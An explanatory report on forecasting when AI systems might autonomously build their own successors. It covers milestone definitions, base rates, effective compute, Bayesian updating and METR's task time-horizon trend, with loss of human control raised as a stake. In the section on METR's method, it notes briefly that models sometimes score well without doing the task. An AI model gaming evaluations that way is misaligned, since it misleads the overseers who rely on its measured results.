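# Forecasting when AI systems could develop their own successors: base rates, trends and uncertainty

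## What is being forecast, and in what terms

An AI system develops its own successor when it carries out the research and engineering for the next, better system without any human researcher taking part. Doing this once is called autonomous successor development, and doing it repeatedly is usually called recursive self-improvement. No AI system has done it yet, but AI companies rely heavily on their current systems to build new ones. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described a February 2026 coding model as "instrumental in creating itself", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research institute RAND. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. It also says of AI developing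 its own successor, "We are not there yet." According to Anthropic, the remaining gap is judgement, as people still decide which problems deserve work and which results to trust.

People want a date because much depends on when AI systems can develop their own successors. While humans do the research, their number and working hours limit how fast AI improves. Without them, Anthropic expects the supply of computing power to determine the pace, and it sees a greater risk that people lose control of the systems. Preparation also takes time. Governments needed decades to build the inspection regimes behind arms-control treaties, and a similar regime for AI would be of little use if it came after AI systems had begun developing their successors. A forecast of 2027 therefore implies a different course of action from a forecast of 2040, even if the forecaster doesn't intend to recommend one.

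### Milestones that sound alike

Building a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). Forecasters have milestones for each. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, includes Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AC does not cover choosing experiments. For that, the group uses Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

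Both definitions describe a choice that a company would make if it had to, so neither requires anyone to leave. At AC, the engineers may still be worth their salaries. SAR comes closer to autonomous successor development. The best human researchers could build a better system without AI help, as people did for most of the field's history, so an AI workforce that outperforms them should be able to as well. But AI researchers well short of the best humans might also build an improved successor, only more slowly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues for this possibility in *Automating AI Research*. He says most progress in AI comes from scaling a system up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which takes little originality. He also defines the event he forecasts by capacity, as a system that could plausibly build its successor. A company might have such a system for some time and still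 keep people in the process.

Another milestone is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI has automated. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, forecasts when that share will exceed 99%. The model assumes that the share approaches 100% but never reaches it. If AI handles a fraction f of the tasks, quickly enough that they never hold anything up, humans can concentrate on the rest, and their effort goes 1/(1 − f) times as far. That factor is 2 at 50% automation, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The last few percentage points therefore increase it by more than all the earlier ones combined, though building a successor at 99% automation would still require people.

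A forecast also depends on the scale of the model being trained. Clark, writing in May 2026, thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept on a model well behind the frontier. He expected this to be harder at the frontier, because those models cost far more and depend on the work of a great many people. Nobody yet has a working recipe for the next frontier model, as somebody already does for a small one. Results from small models can also fail to carry over to larger ones. When Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on a problem in AI safety research, their findings did not transfer cleanly to models of production size.

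A forecast can change a lot depending on the milestone chosen. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026, gives two predictions published on the same day, based on the same evidence and with the same deadline. The forecasters all think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a system better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Someone at the bottom of that range puts SAR above 50% and the harder milestone at 35%, and a reader who saw the two numbers in separate articles could easily think they came from two people who disagreed.

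The effect is most extreme in surveys. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues read the second question as asking about economic deployment as well as capability, which explains some of the 69-year gap but probably not all of it. They also find plenty of disagreement among forecasters who use the same definition. METR's median for 99% automation is 2032, about five years after the SAR forecast. But METR published its forecast nine months earlier and deliberately chose cautious assumptions, so we can't tell how much of the five-year gap comes from the difference in milestones.

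### How to read a forecast

Most of these forecasts give a probability that an event will happen by a certain date. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, puts the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%. Clark gives more than 60% for his version of the event by the same deadline. The Redwood figure leaves a little over 70% for all later years and the possibility that it never happens. Full automation in 2028 would not refute that forecast, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether the events a forecaster rates at 30% happen about that often. Small differences mean little, since the Redwood author calls his own guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they shift when he thinks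 again.

A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened. Before November 2026, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median was the end of 2028. The median need not be the most likely year. If a forecaster thinks the event will happen either within three years or not for a generation, her median may fall in between, when she doesn't expect it to happen.

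Two forecasters can also give the same median but very different ranges. Suppose both give a median of 2032, but one gives an 80% interval of 2030 to 2035 and the other gives 2027 to 2060. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, so the second forecaster sees a one-in-ten chance of the event before 2027, while the first sees almost none. For anyone who has to prepare, that difference matters more than their shared median.

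Some forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues, for example, forecast what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Converting such a forecast into an unconditional one requires a probability for the condition. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance if there is no slowdown and 10% if there is one, and thinks the chance of no slowdown is 70%. Her unconditional probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, so quoting the 60% without its condition overstates what she believes. Conditional forecasts are useful in their own right, though. Sarma and colleagues argue that an unconditional probability of 20% is of little use to a government, because it does not show whether any particular policy would change that probability.

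Last, a published date may be the output of a model or the belief of a person. Forecasters who build models usually know of things the model leaves out, and adjust for them to produce an all-things-considered forecast. The AI Futures Project, for example, bases its all-things-considered views only partly on its model.

### Base rates, effective compute and capability scores

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. If 12 of the last 100 large tunnels opened in the year their builders first promised, then 12% is a sensible starting probability for the next one, before anyone looks at its geology. Choosing the reference class is difficult. For example, Sarma and colleagues mention two precedents for how long a new AI capability might take to spread through the economy. Electrification took two to four decades from first adoption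 to show up in the productivity of American manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The forecast could therefore be months or decades, depending on which precedent is used. The choice is even harder for autonomous successor development, because it has no past cases.

AI systems improve because companies spend more computation on training them and because researchers find methods that get more out of each unit of computation. Effective compute puts both on one scale by multiplying them. A method that reaches the old result with a fifth of the computation counts as a multiplier of 5. METR's simple model assumes that better methods multiply efficiency by 5 each year and that computation grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold. Training computation can be counted, but the efficiency multiplier is harder to establish because judging whether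 two systems reached the same result requires a measure of how capable they are.

No single benchmark stays useful for long, because a test that every new model nearly passes can no longer distinguish between them. On SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, Clark recounts that the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% by spring 2026. A capabilities index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, which puts easy old tests and hard new ones on one scale, even when models have taken different tests. ECI points are not percentages, and the zero is arbitrary. Forecasters watch how many points the best model gains in a year.

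Anthropic and OpenAI each keep an internal version of Epoch's index, and these may not agree with Epoch's. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear account of how Anthropic's version, AECI, differs. He guesses that it includes more coding and agentic tasks (long tasks that a model carries out by itself), while gains in mathematics drive more of Epoch's index at the top end. If he is right, a burst of progress in coding would show up more strongly in Anthropic's figures.

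### Why doubled productivity does not double progress

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies what people get done. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a factor of 4 should mean the company would be as well off with no AI and staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. Hiring four times as many people would be worth less, because people have to coordinate. One can measure uplift as a ratio of the times taken to reach the same result. In the pilot experiment behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a training script with the help of either a newer or an older Claude model. Those with the newer model reached the older model's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, so the uplift was 1.8 relative to using the older model, not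 relative to working without AI.

Acceleration of progress is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than they used to. If effective compute once took a year to grow 13-fold and now takes six months, the pace of progress has doubled. Several steps separate uplift from acceleration, and some of the gain from uplift is lost at each one.

Some of the gain from faster coding is lost first because coding is only part of a researcher's job. A researcher who spends 60% of her time coding, and now codes ten times as fast, finishes her whole job only about 2.2 times as fast, because the other 40% takes just as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, with human review becoming the bottleneck once Claude was producing more code.

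Next, ideas need testing, and tests need computation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

pace of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour doubles and computation stays the same, progress in methods is 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. It doesn't double because the researchers have to test twice as many ideas on the same machines.

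Better methods are only one of the two parts of effective compute. With METR's growth rates, methods that improve 1.46 times as fast raise the yearly growth of effective compute from 13-fold to about 27-fold. Because this growth compounds, doubling its pace would mean 13 × 13 = 169-fold growth in a year. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the rise to 27-fold makes the pace about 29% faster. On these assumptions, doubling the workforce's productivity therefore speeds up progress by less than a third.

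To double the overall pace of progress while training computation grows as before, methods must improve about 2.6 times as fast. Under Tadepalli's formula, that requires researchers to be 5.7 times as productive. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a similar method and gets a range of roughly 4 to 9 times. She adds that the requirement rises over time, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and the productivity gain must keep growing to maintain the new pace. This is why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold acceleration much more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity.

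The exponents in such formulas are guesses, and different people choose different values. In METR's simple model, the exponent on labour is at most 0.35, so doubling the labour makes methods improve at most 1.27 times as fast. Progress can also accelerate without AI assistance, for example when a company buys more computers for its experiments.

### The kinds of evidence

Base rates can give forecasters a starting probability before they look at recent data. Time horizons measure the length of task that an AI can complete unaided with a given reliability, and their trend shows how quickly that length is changing. How far a few years of such data can be extrapolated is a separate statistical question. Tests and controlled trials address the narrower questions of which parts of a researcher's job AI can do now and how much faster people work with it.

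Evidence from inside the companies can show whether progress has sped up where AI does much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its evidence into inputs such as spending on AI agents, the process of research, and outputs such as its capabilities index. Outsiders see only part of this kind of evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative.

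Mathematical models give the date that follows from particular trends and assumptions. Expert forecasts show what informed people believe after considering all this, and the accuracy of their past forecasts gives some idea of how much to trust their current ones. None of these methods settles how much probability to give an outcome that looks plausible but has never happened. That problem is more about reasoning under uncertainty than about AI.

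## Base rates for an event that has never happened

Most histories of AI start with a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so the field has gone 70 years without producing a system that develops its own successor. Counting each year as an attempt gives a base rate of 0/70, which is too low, since the same method would have put the chance of powered flight at zero in 1902. The 70 failures do put an upper limit on the plausible chance of success. If success had a 10% chance every year, a run of 70 failures would occur less than once in a thousand times. By the statistical rule of three, after n failures and no successes, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, which after 70 years is 4.3% a year. To estimate the rate itself, a forecaster also has to say how likely she would have thought success was before the first attempt.

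### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that before the first trial all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* uses billiard balls to reach his answer without calculus.

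Suppose we roll a ball across a table, mark where it stops, and let the fraction of the table to the left of the mark stand for p. We then roll more balls, counting each as a success if it stops to the left of the mark. After n failures, the marked ball is the leftmost of n + 1 balls. The next ball succeeds only if it stops further left, making it the leftmost of n + 2. It is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in the order, so its chance of success is 1/(n + 2). With s successes in n trials, the general formula is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the record had begun with one extra success and one extra failure.

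To look further ahead, multiply the chances of failure. The next trial fails with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), the one after it with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Most of the terms cancel, leaving:

chance of success within the next m trials = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

If each year since 1956 counts as one trial, there have been 70 trials without a success. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success in the next two years is then 1 − 71/73, or about 2.7%. This chance approaches 100% as the forecast period gets longer, so anyone who uses the rule assumes that the event will happen eventually.

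Laplace used 5,000 years of history to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons should be far more confident. His rule suits a person who knows only the past record, and everyone knows more than that about AI.

### Semi-informative priors

The problem with using Laplace's rule here is that it gives a 50% chance of success when there are no trials on record. A forecaster using it in 1956 would have put the probability of human-level AI at 50% within one year and 91% within ten. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* traces the problem to the assumption that all values of p, the chance of success in each trial, are equally likely. Under that assumption, p is as likely to be between 0 and 0.0001 as between 0.3456 and 0.3457, though many real processes rarely succeed.

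*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that the result also depends on the length of a trial. The 91% becomes 83% if a trial lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if it lasts a month. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction. After n years without a success, it gives a probability of m/(n + m) for a success in the next m years. After 70 years, the probability for the next two is 2/72, or 2.8%. The optimistic starting assumption still affects the forecast after that many failures, though the length of a trial hardly matters.

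Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, f. Laplace's rule works as if the record began with one success in two imaginary trials. Davidson's begins with one success in 1/f imaginary trials. After n real failures, that makes one success in n + 1/f trials, so:

chance of success on the next trial = 1/(n + 1/f)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's preferred value was 1/300, which amounts to thinking in 1956 that the project had an even chance of taking more than 299 years. Over m trials, the chance of success is m/(n + m + 1/f − 1), so for the next two years it is 2/371, or 0.5%, a fifth of Laplace's figure. (The full version has another setting for how quickly failures should change the forecaster's mind. Davidson found that it made little difference within the range he thought reasonable.)

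A low f also makes the 70 years of failure weaker evidence that success is far off. Under Laplace's rule, those years cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72. With f at 1/300, they cut it only to 1/370, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from its first 70 years. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 well below 5% must have been relying mainly on a belief that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, and only slightly on the record of failure.

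His own estimates date from March 2021 and are now mainly of historical interest. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost, and estimated the chance that it would exist by the end of 2036. Laplace's rule gave 20%. His version gave 4% when each trial was a calendar year, 8% when trials were based on the amount of research and 15% when they were based on computation. He combined these, gave some initial weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%.

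Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and then received only yearly figures for researchers and computation, plus the news that AGI had not arrived. This person could also use common sense and the history of other technologies, but not information about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving or when AI researchers expect to succeed. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, enters the calculation only as an amount of computation and its cost. Davidson broke this rule in one version, which used guesses about the computation behind a human childhood and the whole of evolution. He warned that leaving out capabilities made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of 2021 were so far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 cut his central estimate from 8% to 4.6%.

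Davidson's 8% is therefore a poor guide to today's prospects, and it concerns a different milestone. An AI system that can build its successor needs to be good at AI research, but not at virtually every cognitive task, which is a reason to choose a higher f. His way of choosing f is too rough to determine how much higher it should be.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer of Davidson's report, called the method "useless", arguing that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Another, discussing *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, objected that technology improves, so later attempts should have a better chance than earlier ones. Davidson had already tested a version of this second objection, using models in which researchers must complete several steps before AGI becomes possible, so that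 success is almost impossible in the early years. After about 50 years, the yearly chance of success in these models was within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model, as long as both gave the same chance of success over the first century.

That answers the objection only for a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain. In Davidson's models, there might be one left or nine. Someone who knows that most of the steps are done, or that a hard one remains, should change their estimate by much more than a factor of two.

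### What counts as a trial

Counting years gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. We could count research effort instead. Suppose the next two years bring as much of it as the past 70 combined. If we divide past effort into 70 equal trials, the next two years hold 70 more, and Laplace's rule gives 1 − 71/141, or about 50%. This is 18 times the probability we get from counting years, although the rule and the record of failure are the same.

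Davidson preferred to count each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial, rather than use fixed units of effort, because ideas get harder to find and the thousandth researcher adds less than the tenth did. Each doubling of effort then counts as the same number of trials, whenever it happens. If research effort has grown by 11% a year since 1956, the rate in his central estimate, it has doubled between ten and eleven times without success, and the next doubling has about a 9% chance of success.

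One could also count units of training computation. In METR's simple model, training computation grows 2.6-fold a year, which would multiply the running total nearly sevenfold in two years.

| What counts as one trial | What the next two years bring | Chance of success under Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | Two more years | 2.7% |
| A 1% increase in all past research effort | Total effort doubles | 9% |
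| A fixed amount of research effort | Total effort doubles | 50% |
| A fixed amount of training computation | Total computation grows 2.6-fold a year | 85% |

Each definition implies a different theory of where breakthroughs come from. Using calendar years makes sense if ideas need time to mature and extra people don't help much, while using fixed units of effort makes sense if every hour of research has the same chance of success. The formula can't be used to tell which theory is right, but the record is evidence against some of them. With steady 2.6-fold growth, the computation definition would also have given an 85% chance of success in each earlier two-year period, and the chance of three such periods passing without success is about 0.3%. Davidson recommends spreading belief over several definitions and giving less weight to those under which the failures so far were unlikely.

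The choice of f matters here too. If one unit is an average past year's worth of effort and f is 1/300, the 50% in the table drops to 16%. The forecaster also has to choose when the trials began, and could reasonably say that nobody seriously tried to automate AI research until about ten years ago. With only ten failures, Laplace's rule gives a 15% chance of success in the next two years, while f = 1/300 gives 0.6%, nearly the same as before.

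### Which cases are comparable

A forecaster has to choose f by looking at how similar projects turned out, which again requires choosing a reference class. No statistical test can determine which class is right, and autonomous successor development has at least four candidates.

**Ambitious technologies.** Davidson considered technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, which he thought the most relevant class. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failed projects, he adjusted his estimate downwards to f = 1/300, with 1/50 as an optimistic alternative. He doubted any value above 1/100, because applying it to every transformative technology scientists were then pursuing would predict more breakthroughs than he found believable. His best data were for another class, notable mathematical conjectures. AI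 Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, had found that an unsolved conjecture of this kind had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. Davidson thought this class the least relevant, because proving a theorem is not much like building a machine.

**Occupations that machines took over completely.** The economist James Bessen followed the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. By 2010, automation largely explained the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, according to Time's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*. That is 0.4% in 60 years. Machines took over parts of many jobs in that period but nearly always left something for people to do, which is a reason for caution about expecting AI to take over the whole of a researcher's job.

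But the figure depends on which lost occupations count as automated. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that another 32 disappeared for lack of demand and five because their technology became obsolete. Counting those five as automated makes the rate six times as high. The census also measures adoption more than capability. Automatic elevators existed by 1900, but Americans took about 50 years to get comfortable with them. Autonomous successor development doesn't require public acceptance, because only one company has to do it once for the event to occur.

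**Predictions by AI researchers.** As a group, AI researchers' past predictions give no usable base rate. To calculate one, we would need hundreds of dated predictions about comparable milestones, so that we could count how many came true on time. Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks enough resolved forecasts to do this. Researchers' predictions are also unstable. Between one large survey and the next, a year later, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

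**Sudden jumps in technological trends.** AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measured how often a technology jumps ahead of its past trend. It expresses the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record of 600 units has been rising by two units a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to leave little doubt.

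Of the 38 trends it examined, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and on average each trend had about one such jump per thousand years. The most dramatic came with nuclear weapons. Explosives had taken roughly a thousand years to go from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power, and in 1945 nuclear weapons reached around 4,500 times. But the size of a jump depends on the curve one fits. The steamship Great Eastern was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was itself accelerating.

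AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its 32% is at best a loose upper limit. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had a big discontinuity and guessed that about a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. From this he estimated a roughly 10% chance that a given technology ever has a large, robust jump. If it does, the chance of the jump coming in any given year is about 1%, which gives 0.1% a year overall. For AI he raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, based on his forecasting experience, not a formula. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that some of the 50 entries were whole fields, such as robotics. A broad field will probably have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare in any one technology, so the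 base rate for AI depends on whether it counts as a field or a single technology.

The last column below shows the chance of success in the next two years implied by each class. These estimates count time in calendar years, and the one for ambitious technologies includes the 70 failures so far.

| Reference class | Rate | Chance in the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies, optimistic | f = 1/50 | 1.7% |
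| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 a year | 1.2% |
| Ambitious technologies, central | f = 1/300 | 0.5% |
| Large, robust jumps in a trend | 0.1% a year | 0.2% |
| Occupations lost to automation | 1 in 271 over 60 years | 0.01% |
| Predictions by AI researchers | Too few resolved cases | No estimate |

The highest figure is more than 100 times the lowest. Averaging them wouldn't help much, because the classes measure different things. The rate for jumps, for example, is the chance that a technology leaps a century ahead of its trend. That chance matters a lot to someone who thinks successor development is far off on current trends, but hardly at all to someone who thinks the trend will get there by 2028 anyway.

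### Moving a base rate with evidence

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, determines how far new evidence should move a base rate. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 2/73 means two chances for the event and 71 against, so the odds are 2 to 71. The forecaster then asks how probable the evidence would be if the event were near, and how probable if it weren't. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and:

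new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose AI systems pass a demanding test of research skill. A forecaster thinks the systems would have an 80% chance of passing by now if successor development were less than two years away, and a 4% chance if it were further off. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds that successor development is less than two years away rise from 2:71 to 40:71, and the probability rises from 2.7% to 40/111, or about 36%.

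The same evidence raises one forecaster's estimate from Davidson's 0.5% to about 10%, and another's from 50% to 95%. To consider the event more likely than not, a forecaster who started at 2.7% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 36, and one who started at 0.5% needs a ratio of about 185. Separating the starting probability from the evidence helps identify the source of a disagreement, because two people may read the same test results in the same way and still be far apart if they chose different reference classes.

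People tend to forget to ask how likely the evidence would be if successor development were not near. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, which is what one would expect if it were near. But this might also be fairly common in worlds where the last part of research takes another 15 years to automate. If the chance of seeing it is 95% in the first case and 50% in the second, the likelihood ratio is only 1.9, and the evidence raises a probability of 2.7% to 5%.

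A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. Two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, would have a combined ratio of 400 and raise a probability of 2.7% to 92%. But a high score on a coding benchmark and a high share of AI-written code both result largely from models being good at coding, so once a forecaster has allowed for one, the other should change her estimate much less. A forecaster who counts trials in units of research effort has already used the growth in AI investment, and can't use it again as evidence that the event is near.

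### Whether base rates still matter

The main argument for starting from base rates is that it disciplines the forecaster. A forecaster who begins with the latest results tends to build a story in which each step leads naturally to the next, and past extrapolations of technology often went wrong this way. If she starts from a low number instead, she has to say how strong her evidence is, and others can check whether it supports her conclusion. Davidson intended the method only as a starting point. A reader who settles on 5% can then ask whether everything the method leaves out should raise or lower that estimate.

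However, a record of failures is poor evidence once someone can measure how close success is. Davidson agrees, noting that nobody needs a base rate to predict the next iPhone's release if Apple has announced the date. He says the same of goals where progress is measurable and steady, such as increasing the number of transistors on a chip.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how much a direct measurement can add to a base rate. At the end of 1918, aeroplanes had been flying for 15 years and none had made the crossing. Laplace's rule gives a 1/17 chance, or 6%, for the following year. But Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further, and lacked only the range to cover about 1,600 miles in one hop. In 1919 two British airmen made the crossing at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone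 following the range of aeroplanes could have seen that a crossing was close, even though none had yet succeeded.

Forecasters now have measurements of that sort for AI, including the length of tasks that systems complete and their results on research work. People who favour base rates reply that the comparison with flight is too optimistic, because everyone in 1918 knew how wide the Atlantic was, while nobody knows what score on which test corresponds to a system that can build its successor. A forecaster therefore has to guess how much progress is needed as well as how fast it will happen. She also has to guess the likelihood ratios, since no one has observed the run-up to such an event. If she uses a ratio of 20 when the correct value is 3, her forecast will be 36% instead of 8%.

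That reply is right about the measurements, but it doesn't justify relying on the base rates above. They range from 0.01% to 2.7% when calendar years are the trials, and up to 85% under other definitions, so a forecaster can find one to suit almost any view she already holds. We also don't know how well the method would have done in the past. Davidson hoped someone would test it on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but had not done so himself. For a two-year forecast, a forecaster would do better to treat 0.5% or 2.7% as a reminder of how strong her other evidence needs to be than as an estimate to average with it.

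No AI system has built its own successor, so there are no past cases to count. Base rates are more useful for smaller questions that have past cases, such as how often a steady trend in computing lasted another two years, or how long the last manual part of a job stayed manual after machines had taken over the rest.

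## The trend in how long a task AI can complete

The best-known steady trend in AI is the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves. METR has tracked it since March 2025, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours.

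The 12 hours measure how difficult the task is, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks range from questions that take a person a few seconds to projects that take about 30 hours. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result.

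METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI systems and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time and relies on an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026).

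Each AI model attempts every task multiple times, usually six or eight, with software that lets it use tools. Staff review suspicious runs because a model sometimes finds a way to score well without doing the task.

Models complete nearly all of the shortest tasks and few of the longest. METR describes the decline with an S-shaped logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR chooses h and β for each model to fit its results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for an 80% chance gives:

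80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's results for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, which makes its 80% horizon about a tenth of its 50% horizon. It succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about an hour and ten minutes.

Finally, METR takes the models that led the field when they came out, plots the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the logarithms are base 2, the slope is the number of doublings per year, so a slope of 2 means a doubling time of six months. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the points to rise steadily.

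### The series and its revisions

The original paper covered models from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the length of task AI can complete doubled about every 7 months. METR announced the result in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and said it expected agents to manage a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend lasted another two to four years.

The first big revision, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53. This brought the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models made the trend steeper. Changing the tasks therefore shortened the estimated doubling time since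 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, though the models were much the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones.

METR published its latest revision on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about one working week. Twenty months earlier, METR had forecast that AI would be able to complete week-long tasks in two to four years.

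| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Faisal, on METR's November 2026 update | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

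The three January rows come from one analysis and differ only in where the line starts. A later start gives a faster trend, which could mean progress is speeding up or that a line through fewer points is less reliable. The data don't yet show which is true, because four differently shaped curves fit them about equally well (Moss, 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*).

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

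METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon to estimate it, because the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model passes nearly everything, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long. Opus 4.6 had almost reached that stage. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's 95% interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that it solved 14 of the collection's 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR on such figures, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

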